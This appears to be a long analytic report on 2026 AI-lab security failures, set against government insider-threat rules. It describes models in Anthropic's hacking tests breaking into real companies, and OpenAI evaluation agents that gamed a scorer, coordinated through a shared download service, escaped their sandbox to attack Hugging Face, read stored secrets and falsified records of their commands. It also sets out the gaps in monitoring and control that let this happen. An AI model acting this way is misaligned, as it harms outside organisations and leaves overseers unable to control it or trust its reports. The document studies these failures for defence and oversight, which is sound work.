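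The company's August risk report describes what may be the same incident. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, an outside tip in April led Anthropic to a few contractors at data-labelling companies, whose staff write and rate answers used in training. The contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a kind of password that lets a program use a model. This access was available for several weeks and included Mythos Preview for about two of them. Anthropic cut it off within 90 minutes of learning about it and fixed the flaw the same day. Nobody took model weights or customer data. The dates fit Bloomberg's story, but The Next Web does not connect the two incidents, and Bloomberg's contractor evaluated models rather than labelling data.

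These contractors knowingly went beyond their assigned work, and Anthropic's error was to leave them a way to do it. The company did not notice the misuse itself, but once somebody reported it, Anthropic reacted much faster than Google had with Ding's laptop.

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, that such a leak "was bound to happen" because 40 companies probably meant thousands of users. He also said that China must already have reached the model, but his only evidence for this guess was the forum's success. His estimate of the number of users is the stronger point, because need-to-know applies to individual people, and nobody at Anthropic had hired or met most of the users at the 40 approved companies.

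### Eleven months without filters or logs

A less noticeable error affected far more contractors. From May 2025 Anthropic ran filters on its newest models to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. Until April 2026 these filters did not work on the platforms where contractors rated and tested the models. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

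A software flag meant only for internal use switched off both the filters' blocking and their logging, so no reviewer received a record of what the filters would have caught. Outside companies had vetted the contractors, and Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 a person who wanted to misuse the models could probably have got a job with one of those companies.

Anthropic later had one of its models read every message people had sent during the period. The model marked 1,197 conversations as high risk, most of which came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clear misuse. The company thought the gap was very unlikely to have raised the risk to the public, but finding it made the company think similar unknown problems were more likely.

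Anthropic could have caught the error when it prepared its first risk report, published in February 2026. It assessed these dangers in the report but did not consider the contractor platforms. It has since raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

### Security tests with the internet left on

Before releasing a model, Anthropic measures how well it can hack. In a typical exercise, the model has to break into a machine on a private network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The model runs without its usual safeguards against hacking so that the test measures its full ability. The sandbox therefore has to protect everyone else.

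The company Irregular built some of these exercises. Anthropic told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the sandbox was connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Several models attacked real systems as a result. Irregular had given one fictional target a name that matched a real web domain. In four runs, a model broke into the company that owned the domain and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In two other cases, models took credentials from a security firm and got into a third organisation's application. Two of the three victims had not noticed the intrusions until Anthropic contacted them, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third when it published its account.

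Anthropic found the break-ins only because OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its own agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company. Two days later Anthropic began searching the records of 141,006 test runs, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. It had held the evidence since April without looking at it, just as Google had recorded Ding's uploads without checking the records.

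Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which the company found in August while gathering records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The connection problem had therefore affected tests for about six months. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

One of Anthropic's main reassurances is that its monitoring would probably reveal a model that had started to misbehave badly. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that the company had failed to notice these break-ins until another company's trouble prompted it to look. He overstated the scale by writing that the internet was open in all 141,006 runs, when Anthropic had described them as runs where access was possible, but his objection does not depend on the number.

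Either company could have caught the problem. Anthropic lists several missed opportunities, including checking every connection before a test, monitoring the test live, and reading the records more closely afterwards. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains why monitoring and reviewing the tests were difficult. Irregular's customers usually want results within 48 to 72 hours, and a test involves thousands of simulations. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the advanced simulations went wrong, usually after hundreds of steps. The records of a hacking exercise are also full of attacks, so an alarm that looks for attacks will go off constantly.

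These are good reasons for missing a rare event in a huge log, but they don't explain why nobody tried to open a public web page from a test machine. Irregular checked its fictional names against real companies but missed the domain, which was little known. Several of its other customers' tests had the same problem.

### A new explanation, and new checks

Anthropic had been tightening its security since early April. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, reduced the number of accounts with standing access to systems that hold model weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had overlooked tests in this work, especially those run by outside companies. For those, it had been "largely relying on a single layer of defense", the sandbox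 configuration.

Anthropic paused its hacking tests after the July discovery and resumed them with more safeguards. Somebody must now verify that the sandbox is isolated before each test. Monitoring software can block a model that tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access, then end the task and alert a person. The instructions now tell the model not to use the internet. Previously they said only that it had no access. Outside testers must follow the same practices and confirm that each exercise has a solution, because a model facing an impossible task is more likely to look for another way out. Irregular disabled the exercise whose fictional name matched a real domain and plans to recheck such names before each run, since somebody can register a matching domain at any time.

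Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, which had apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it said it should not have relied so heavily on the models' own statements about their beliefs. Its further experiments suggested the models tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real and were reckless in pursuing their task. The company still thinks proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. The September account is more convincing, because the open connection explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why some kept going after signs that the targets were real.

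METR has agreed to investigate independently, with access to records and staff. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer who founded the security company ImmuniWeb, raised the prospect of criminal liability in SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'*. He argued that prosecutors would have to investigate if a company that the misconfigured test broke into filed a complaint.

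### Slips, mistakes and latent conditions

Anthropic attributed both March accidents to "human error," but the phrase covers different problems that need different remedies. James Reason, a psychologist who studied industrial and transport accidents, separated them in *Human Error* (1990). A slip happens when a person has a sound plan but carries it out wrongly, like a driver who presses the wrong pedal. Reason called it a lapse when the person forgets a step. A mistake happens when the person carries out the plan as intended but the plan is wrong, like a driver who follows an outdated map.

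Reason also studied the problems that exist before anyone makes an error, which he came to call latent conditions. They come from decisions by designers and managers, and can stay harmless for years until someone's error or an unusual event triggers them. He pictured an organisation's defences as slices of Swiss cheese, where an accident happens only if the holes in every slice line up, so an organisation with only one defence can have an accident through a single hole.

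Anthropic's failures fit this scheme fairly well, although it is not always clear from the public accounts who did what. The last column of the table lists a simple suggested check for each failure.

| Failure | Latent condition | What set it off | A check that might have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website files | Uploads were public unless somebody changed a setting | Staff left private files on the default, a slip or lapse | Search the store without logging in |
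| Source code | The release process let debugging files through | Somebody included one, probably a slip | Automatically reject any release that contains one |
| Mythos Preview | Contractors could reach models outside their assigned work | Deliberate misuse | Log in as a contractor and see what opens |
| Missing filters | One flag turned off both blocking and logging | Staff applied it to contractors' traffic, a slip or a mistake | Send a forbidden request through a contractor's account |
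| Security tests | The sandbox had an internet connection | Staff ran tests in the belief that it was sealed, a mistake | Try to open a public web page from inside |

Telling staff to be more careful does little to prevent slips, because people make them while doing routine tasks with little attention. A safer default or an automatic block works better. Mistakes are harder to catch, because the person who makes one believes the plan is right and will probably approve it again if asked to recheck it. The second check has to come from a person or system that does not share that belief.

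Anthropic's experience shows how easily a second check can fail. During 2026, its automated monitors flagged some faulty training exercises, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms and left the exercises in use. The company also tried new monitoring software on the records of the hacking incidents. One type of monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning after the event, would have missed the most worrying case because the reasoning contained a persuasive argument that the model's surroundings were simulated. The live monitors Anthropic now uses reliably caught such behaviour.

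### What an air gap would have prevented

A classified site with an air gap, which does not depend on software settings, would have avoided the harm to outside companies. Irregular's sandbox was connected to the internet because of one wrong setting. An air gap would make some tests less realistic, however, since Irregular argues that certain tests need controlled internet access to imitate real attackers.

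But a classified network has real machines on it too. A model that reached them through a similar misunderstanding might treat these government systems as part of the exercise and attack them. Agencies that test models' hacking abilities under the June 2026 executive order therefore need to separate the test machines from the rest of the classified network as well as from the internet.

The forum users could not have reached Mythos Preview from home if it had run only behind an air gap. They would have needed somebody inside to use it for them and carry out the results. A contractor at an authorised terminal could still have opened a model unrelated to their work, unless the site limited which models each account could open or had someone watching.

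Whether a closed network would have prevented the two March leaks depends on where staff kept the material. Drafts stored there would have been safe from the public, though if the store was open by default, everyone with an account could have read them, much as Teixeira could read intelligence reports on JWICS. But a press office writes for publication and probably keeps its drafts on a connected system. A programme that distributes software also has to move each release from the closed network to a connected one. Whoever moves it has a good chance to inspect it, but may copy the debugging file across with everything else.

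An air gap would not have helped with the missing filters, because a flag that disables blocking and logging has the same effect on a closed network. Isolation could even make such errors last longer. Outsiders discovered the website files and the source code and tipped off Anthropic about the contractors, but outside researchers and journalists would be unable to notice such problems at a classified site.

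## AI systems left running unattended: a 2019 training run and a 2026 evaluation

Anthropic ran misconfigured hacking tests for about six months before noticing that models had reached real companies. OpenAI staff noticed problems much sooner. Between late May and early July 2026, they saw three signs that agents (AI models that carry out long tasks with tools such as a command line) were getting past the limits of their test environment. The tests continued, and over the weekend of 11 July hundreds of agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

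OpenAI had a much smaller accident in 2019, which is easier to follow because only one thing went wrong.

### A reversed sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) describes training GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to continue a passage from a book in a cheerful tone. People read four possible continuations and picked the happiest. The team used these choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score any continuation. They then trained GPT-2 to score higher over about two million practice attempts.

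A model that chases only the score drifts into gibberish that happens to score well. The team therefore subtracted a penalty for text that the model would have been unlikely to write before this training:

R = r − β log(π/ρ)

R is the reward used in training, and r is the reward model's score. π is the probability the model in training gives to a continuation, ρ is the probability the original model gives to the same text, and β sets the strength of the penalty.

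While reorganising the code, somebody reversed the sign of the reward. In words, the effect was this:

- Intended: reward = score − penalty
- With the bug: reward = −score − penalty

Suppose a cheerful sentence scores 2, an obscene one scores −3, and each has a penalty of 1. The correct formula gives the cheerful sentence a reward of 1 and the obscene one −4. With the bug, the cheerful sentence gets −3 and the obscene one gets 2, so training pushes the model towards obscenity.

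The model kept writing fluent English because the bug reversed the penalty for strange text twice, once along with the whole formula and once on its own, so the penalty still worked. If only the whole formula had been reversed, the penalty would have become a bonus and the model would have produced obvious nonsense. Human raters had instructions to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative. The reversed formula rewarded such text, so the model quickly learned to write nothing else, however innocent the opening.

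The researchers were asleep and found the problem only after training had finished. They suggested borrowing Toyota's Andon cord, which any assembly-line worker can pull to stop production when they see a fault, so that any rater could stop the training. The suggestion makes most sense for runs in which freelance raters judged the model's newest output while it was still learning. Those raters were reading the text as it got worse, but they could only choose the least bad of four options.

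A cord like this needs someone who can see the fault and is allowed to stop the line. OpenAI had such people on call in 2026.

### What OpenAI was testing

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can hack. In each task, an agent has to use a particular flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden string called a flag. OpenAI ran the tasks in sandboxes without direct internet access. It switched off the models' usual safeguards against hacking, as Anthropic did in its own tests. Each agent was supposed to work alone, but all could download software from the same internal service.

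The tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The agents rarely gave up on them. They used the download service as a message board, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed there were among those 198.

The evaluation group METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, reported the scale of the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents communicated on the main board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95 per cent of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

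In its first account of the attack, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were trying to steal the test solutions. METR concluded instead that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automatic scorer worked. Within hours of finding one another, they had worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks, but they thought the scorer might check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer made no such check, so the attack could not have improved their results.

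According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one, obtained passwords and keys for its live systems, and downloaded four private code repositories. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that, according to Hugging Face, the only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that appeared to be linked to hacking tests. Inside OpenAI, agents gained administrator control of a research cluster and read 956 stored secrets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that some of those secrets were credentials for the company's own security monitoring tool. OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

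### Who received each alert

OpenAI's technical report records what the staff involved noticed and most of what they decided, but not their names or how many were on duty. Times are in UTC, seven hours ahead of OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco.

| Date | Who noticed what | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| About Tuesday 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet | No action recorded |
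| Saturday 27 June | A monitoring tool reported a scan of the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
| Sunday 5 July | A monitoring alert followed the crash of the download service, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
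| Sunday 19 July, 12:03 | The monitoring tool reported unusual use of credentials | Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 |

The decision on 27 June is the hardest to defend, although it had some justification. OpenAI doesn't give the responders' reasons. They probably thought the test explained the alert, because they had found agents hacking during a hacking test. But they had also found agents talking to one another, which no part of the test called for. In James Reason's terms this was a mistake rather than a slip, because the responders seem to have followed a reasonable plan for a contained test when the test was no longer contained.

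The team that had seen agents reach the internet a month earlier could have told the responders so, but OpenAI's account gives no indication that it did. The leaders who handled the crash on 5 July still did not know about the message board the responders had discovered. At Otis, supervisors deliberately kept what they knew about Teixeira from security officials. OpenAI does not describe anyone deliberately withholding information, but the effect was similar.

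The inaction in late May may have done the most harm. Training continued through June with the message board and the route to the internet still open, and the research model behind most of the attack was trained in these conditions. OpenAI later found that during one of the training runs that produced this model, agents increasingly probed off-limits systems and their unauthorised communication became more serious. One agent, which was supposed to recreate a program without seeing the original, obtained the original, copied it and earned a reward. As in 2019, training was rewarding the wrong behaviour, and OpenAI noticed the pattern only when it reviewed the records.

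The responders on 5 July treated the problem as a break-in to one service. They closed the holes they knew about and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the message board. Agents were back on the internet through the rebuilt service by 00:06 on 8 July.

### Five days without an alert

According to METR, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in the new round of tests, and the main message board appeared on the evening of 8 July. More than 50 agents were using it within a few hours. Activity peaked on Saturday 11 July, when the agents first ran their own commands on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one server to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

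OpenAI's report describes no alert between 5 and 19 July. The company already had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. It used this on many training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these evaluations. The reasoning was often frank. One agent noted that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked credential and that this was "arguably unauthorized."

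A large share of the agents stopped at the same time around the start of 12 July, and METR could not find out why. Hugging Face's security staff shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI still did not know that its models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was safe.

The 19 July alert arrived at 5:03 on a Sunday morning in San Francisco. OpenAI doesn't say when a person first looked at it, but responders didn't begin stopping the runs for more than five and a half hours. During that time, the agents read the 956 secrets and took control of one of the machines underneath the test environment. Three minutes before the shutdown began, one agent solved its assigned task in the intended way.

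Even then, OpenAI was slow to stop everything. On 20 July it blocked new ExploitGym runs and identified a connection between its agents and the Hugging Face attack. By 23 July it believed it had shut down every job that used the research model or closely related models, but on 29 July it found another version still running.

All three automatic alerts came at weekends, one of them over the Independence Day holiday. Thin staffing may explain some of the delay on 19 July. On 27 June, however, staff were available, investigated the alert and let the run continue, so a larger weekend shift would have changed the outcome only if its staff had judged the alert differently.

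### Thirty minutes to explain an alert

OpenAI published two accounts on 26 August that differ slightly on the early signs. In the technical report, OpenAI concedes that some of these signs "could have triggered an earlier response". The accompanying blog post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says they "should" have.

The most relevant remedy is a new rule under which severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This makes pausing the default, whereas in June the run continued because nobody saw a good enough reason to stop it. The company is also working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody answers the page.

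On 19 July, a pause after 30 minutes would have come about two hours before the agents read the secrets. It is less clear what the rule would have achieved on 27 June, because that alert was accurate and the responders thought they could explain it. The rule's effect depends largely on what counts as a false alarm during a hacking test. OpenAI is writing criteria for this, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents, which the responders had evidence of in June.

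Other changes deal with the tests themselves:

- OpenAI now requires monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in an evaluation or in training by reward.
- Risky tests run in more strongly isolated sandboxes, with tighter limits on network connections.
- The company is clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.
- It is training models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken or impossible.

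OpenAI also paused reward-based training on its newest models, and at the end of August its largest planned run was still on hold.

OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about what they were doing. But OpenAI had improved its monitoring using what it learned from this incident, so the result is weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle an unfamiliar problem. A page would also have helped only if the person who received it had stopped the run.

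In October, CNA reported METR's estimate that only about 75 to 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable was eligible for monitoring. The review behind this estimate examined the system as it stood on or before 21 July, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The review also found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not checked the fixes.

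The new arrangements may already have proved too slow to stop an escaped agent. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, and its complaint describes an agent that escaped its sandbox during a training run on 20 September. It alleges that OpenAI detected the escape within minutes, but that the run continued for another two hours before human reviewers intervened. No court has tested the claim, and it is unclear from the reports whether OpenAI classed the alert as severe enough for the 30-minute rule. OpenAI paused the training of new models in late September after a series of incidents with agents, according to The Insider's *Исследователи нашли в системе мониторинга OpenAI уязвимость*.

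The complaint also says OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 occasions when it lost control of agents, but had publicly reported only 27. Not all of these were successful attacks. OpenAI replies in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

### Whether an AI model can be an insider

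*Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments should treat the AI models they use as possible insider threats, because models now have both authorised access and the ability to do harm with it. The US defence department runs models on classified networks, and experiments have shown that models can sabotage work, lie about it and try to escape oversight. Yet most insider-threat rules refer to "a person" or "personnel", so an agency's programme for monitoring its staff may not cover a model that reads the same files.

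The memo adapts its remedies from those for people. Agencies would test a model in conditions like those of its job, monitor it continuously, and decide in advance what behaviour should lead them to revoke its access.

In the OpenAI incident, the agents built their first message board using a shared login that OpenAI had given them for the download service, before they exploited any flaw. Teixeira similarly used access meant for maintenance to read intelligence. METR found that about 7 per cent of the agents whose records it examined had falsified the record of some of their commands. These were small trials, and the agents wanted to deceive the automatic scorer, not human investigators. Before the attack, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) had concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without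 human knowledge.

Pistillo and colleagues go further and call models "functionally indistinguishable" from human insiders, which is too strong. Two-person integrity works because the second person may object, but copies of one model tend to make the same choices. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90 per cent joined in. Some refused, including one that wrote that the others were "clearly infrastructure hacking. We should not." But OpenAI doesn't describe any of them alerting a human or having a way to do so. The agents did develop signals such as HOLD and STOP to keep out of one another's way, which in a sense gave them an Andon cord among themselves. One agent paused because it doubted that an attack was authorised, then carried on when another posted "GO".

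Vetting and punishment also work differently for models than for people. A model has no debts or foreign relatives for an investigator to check, and it can't go to prison. But a company can put a model through thousands of staged temptations before trusting it, read its reasoning afterwards and switch off every copy it controls. Google could do none of this with Ding. These are large advantages, but OpenAI was not monitoring written reasoning, the most valuable of them, on the evaluations that went wrong.

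The comparison can also misplace blame. Ding had his own reasons to betray Google, whereas OpenAI's models had been rewarded in training for breaking rules, and OpenAI then gave them impossible tasks with the safeguards off. In later experiments, adding the instructions and software used in OpenAI's public products cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure more than a hundredfold. An organisation that files such an incident under "insider threat" may tighten its controls on the model and overlook the carelessness of the employees who saw the warnings.

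On a classified network, an air gap would have protected Hugging Face, but the agents could still have found one another through a shared service. An officer who received the alert would have faced the same question that OpenAI's staff faced on 27 June, probably with fewer cleared colleagues to ask on a Saturday.

### Limits on the outside inquiry

METR did not check who at OpenAI received which alert, or whether their decisions were reasonable. The agreed scope excluded OpenAI's investigation and remedies, the events in May, and the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems. The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but almost all the records METR read were from 7 July or later. Nearly everything known about the warnings OpenAI missed therefore comes from OpenAI itself.

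In a New York Times report that The Indian Express republished, Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, said that the inquiry had covered only a small part of events and "arguably not even the most important parts". He thought the compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure mattered more for judging the incident's severity. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejected the idea that trade secrets justify such limits, because outsiders manage to inspect nuclear and aircraft systems. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report also left out the exact instructions it had given the agents.

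Three researchers had only six days at OpenAI's offices to study about 1,300 records, many of them millions of words long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material, although copies of that model had taken part in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called its analysis "very credulous" about what the agents had written.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report. METR says the company removed nothing important without an explanation in the text, and it praises OpenAI's staff for sharing more data when asked. It also admits that not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI calls the collaboration an important precedent for the industry.

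Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and the release of the attack's details so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. European law may not have required OpenAI even to report the incident to the authorities. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* explains that the EU's duty to report serious incidents begins when a company puts a model on the market, and OpenAI never put the model that caused most of the damage on the market.

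The review of OpenAI's monitoring system had similar limits. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which the company could remove sensitive information. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees, according to UA.News' *Evaluators find vulnerabilities in OpenAI monitoring system*. The review ended on 11 August, so it can't show whether he is keeping that promise.

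## What the security rules require

After an alert reached OpenAI early on Sunday 19 July 2026, its staff took more than five and a half hours to begin stopping the runs that had caused it. The American rules for SCIFs (secure rooms for handling classified intelligence), which are old and precise, allow 15 minutes to respond to a burglar alarm, or five if secret papers have been left out in the room. The equivalent rules for AI systems that run overnight are new and mostly voluntary, and they omit some of the steps that would have mattered most at OpenAI.

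### Where the rules come from

The alarm times come from Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 705, in force since May 2010, and its accompanying technical standards. SCIFs, including those that contractors run, must follow both. An AI company that keeps its own unclassified models in an ordinary data centre doesn't have to.

The other main source is SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency. Many of the controls contain blanks for the organisation to fill in. For example, one requires the organisation to rescreen its staff periodically but lets it choose how often. An organisation that picks a weak value can therefore comply in full and still be insecure.

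Two documents from 2026 adapt this catalogue to AI developers. RAND drew its 262 controls for SL3 from it. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their SL5 draft as an "overlay", which fills in some of the catalogue's blanks and adds guidance but leaves the rest in place. The draft covers only measures that take years to prepare. Thiergart and colleagues expect companies to take most of the ordinary measures from existing standards, so a measure's absence from the draft doesn't always mean that they thought it unnecessary.

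### Equipment left unattended

At Otis, people left their computers unlocked and asked a neighbour to watch them. The device lock control in SP 800-53 addresses this. The organisation can require users to lock their screens before they walk away, make screens lock automatically after a period it chooses, or do both, though only automatic locking helps when someone forgets.

The SL5 draft does not mention screen locks or end-of-day checks. End-of-day checks are routine in government offices that hold classified material. Whoever closes up uses a standard checklist (form SF 701) to confirm that the safes are locked and the desks are clear. A second form, SF 702, stays with each safe and records who opened it, who closed it and who checked it. An AI company could copy both forms at almost no cost. They work less well in a building that never closes, like the one at Otis, because nobody is the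 last to leave. Such a site would have to do the check at each change of shift.

ICD 705 sets alarm response times for empty rooms according to how secrets are stored there. In closed storage, staff lock everything in safes approved by the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, and someone must respond to an alarm within 15 minutes. In open storage, papers and equipment stay out in the room, and the limit is five minutes. An intruder there can pick up a drive at once, without having to break into a safe.

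Thiergart and colleagues apply both limits to SL5 facilities, with sensors at every entry point and motion detectors inside. A hall of AI machines presumably counts as open storage, since a running cluster can't be locked in a safe overnight. If so, a company with a data centre far from the nearest town would need its own guards on site.

These alarms are meant to detect intruders, but an employee with a valid badge and code can enter without setting one off, so they would not have caught any of the insiders in the earlier cases. At Los Alamos, any of the 26 people who could enter the NEST vault alone could have taken the drives at any time, however quickly the guards responded to alarms.

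Old hardware is easy to overlook. A failed disk that a technician removes from a server may still hold part of a model. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends secure storage for retired equipment, a record of everyone who handles it, and proper destruction. Los Alamos lacked such a record in 2003 and 2004, when officials believed that staff had destroyed missing disks without documenting it.

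### Five levels of staff

The SL5 draft assigns every job one of five "sensitivity levels", according to how close it brings a person to the protected models. The levels are a private company's version of government clearances. The draft describes the main differences between the levels, and a separate document defines them fully.

| Level | Checks and monitoring | What the employee must accept |
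|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Background disclosure form; periodic criminal checks and account audits; at level 1, new screening every 18 months | A standard confidentiality agreement and monitoring |
| 3 | More monitoring | Reporting foreign contacts; limits on second jobs |
| 4 | Interviews with the employee and with referees | Giving notice of travel; dual authorisation |
| 5 (custodians of model weights) | Intensive monitoring; new screening every 13 months | Special rules for custodians; restrictions after leaving the company |

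Ding hid his foreign contacts, second jobs and travel from Google. Google already had rules about second jobs and remote work from abroad, but Ding didn't mention that he was doing either. The new levels would have helped only if somebody had checked what he declared against other records, such as his logins from China. Frequent screening might do some of this checking, though a background check is unlikely to reveal a conversation with a recruiter.

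The disclosure form is modelled on SF-86, the US security clearance questionnaire, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may legally use. Thiergart and colleagues say this may not be enough against a foreign state, and they list it among their open questions. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, from June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies. These may include "assisting with personnel vetting", according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

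### Doors, escorts and pairs

The SL5 draft calls for a vestibule with two interlocking doors at every entrance to a protected area. The second door opens only after the first has closed and the person inside has proved their identity in more than one way. Sensors detect anyone who follows close behind. The identity checks should stop people from using a colleague's badge on his behalf, as Ding's intern did, because a badge alone would not open the second door.

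People at level 5 may move around inside without an escort. Everybody else, including level 4 employees and vendors who come to repair a machine, needs a level 5 escort throughout the visit, and the company logs what they do. Two authorised people must be present at all times, which is stricter than the practice at Otis, where members of the night crew could be alone for hours.

The escort rule may also be too strict to work. The draft's protected areas, called Red Zones, include every room from which staff can reach the secure network, such as a research office in San Francisco. Level 5 is for the few people who look after the weights. Read literally, the draft would therefore require ordinary researchers to work under escort all day. A company would be tempted to solve this by moving hundreds of researchers up to level 5, which would make the level much less selective. The draft is still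 at version 0.1 and is open for comment.

The draft requires dual authorisation for operations on the weights themselves, such as copying them to another site. At least one of the two approvers must be a level 5 custodian. A company can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key in two, so that neither half works alone. SP 800-53 warns that pairs who always approve each other's requests may start to collude, so organisations should consider rotating them. It also warns that a second signature takes time, which is dangerous in an emergency.

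That second warning applies to an AI system that is misbehaving at the weekend. It is sensible to let one person stop a run and require two to restart it. The draft lets each company decide which actions need two people, so a company could require two people to stop a run and only one to restart it without breaking any rule.

### Keeping engineers away from the weights

A sensitivity level, like a clearance, describes how far a company trusts a person. It doesn't enforce need-to-know, and Teixeira had a valid clearance. Thiergart and colleagues address this mainly through network design. They put the weights of the most capable models in "Weight Enclaves", isolated sections of the network with as little software as possible. Each enclave occupies a single building. Systems that don't need the weights stay outside, and so do the people who use them.

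Engineers who keep the machines running are harder to exclude. The draft addresses this with a chip designed to protect the model's weights even from the computer it is plugged into. The weights reach the chip encrypted, and the chip decrypts them internally and encrypts whatever it sends back. An engineer with full control of the surrounding computer could then look for a fault without being able to read the model. At Otis, by contrast, permission to maintain the network included permission to read the reports on it.

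Today's chips only partly manage this. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, memory protection still depends on the host computer's main processor, and the security guarantees don't cover attackers who tamper with the hardware. Designers have to include the missing features before a chip is manufactured, which is one reason reaching SL5 takes years.

### Systems that run out of hours

Inside a Weight Enclave, machines run only approved code. Somebody has to test and cryptographically sign each program first, and the chips reject anything without a valid signature. Staff can't look for bugs by typing commands and trying things out, as engineers normally do. Someone who finds a fault at night would still have to write a fix, test it and get it signed before running it.

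A signature shows that a program is the version somebody approved, not that the program is correct. The reversed sign that trained OpenAI's model to write obscenities in 2019 could also have passed this process, unless one of the tests had involved reading the model's output.

Outside the enclaves the rules are looser, because the draft is meant for companies whose AI models do much of the research. Models there may write and run experiments that no human has fully reviewed, as long as each experiment stays in a confined environment with limited privileges. OpenAI's hacking tests in July 2026 used broadly the same arrangement, and the agents escaped. Thiergart and colleagues class a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developers did not intend) as a kind of insider threat, but they leave specific measures against it to a later version.

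Logging gets more attention. The draft calls for tamper-evident logs of the checks on the chips' software, so that nobody can edit them undetected. This is useful because METR found agents falsifying records of their own commands. RAND recommends cameras and entry logs at computing facilities, with the recordings kept for 90 days. Google's investigators reviewed the footage of Ding's intern within a month, so 90 days would have been enough. But Ding's five months in China had ended nine months before anyone became suspicious, so the entry logs for that period would have been gone.

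Logs are only useful if somebody acts on them, and the draft's most important gap is in its rules for responding to alerts. It asks companies to detect and respond to attempts to take data out, and to suspend people's access when signs of risk appear. It sets a deadline of five or 15 minutes for responding to a motion detector in an SL5 facility, but no time limit for answering an alert from a computer system, such as one about an AI agent with stolen credentials. It also doesn't require a named person on call or software that automatically stops a run when nobody answers.

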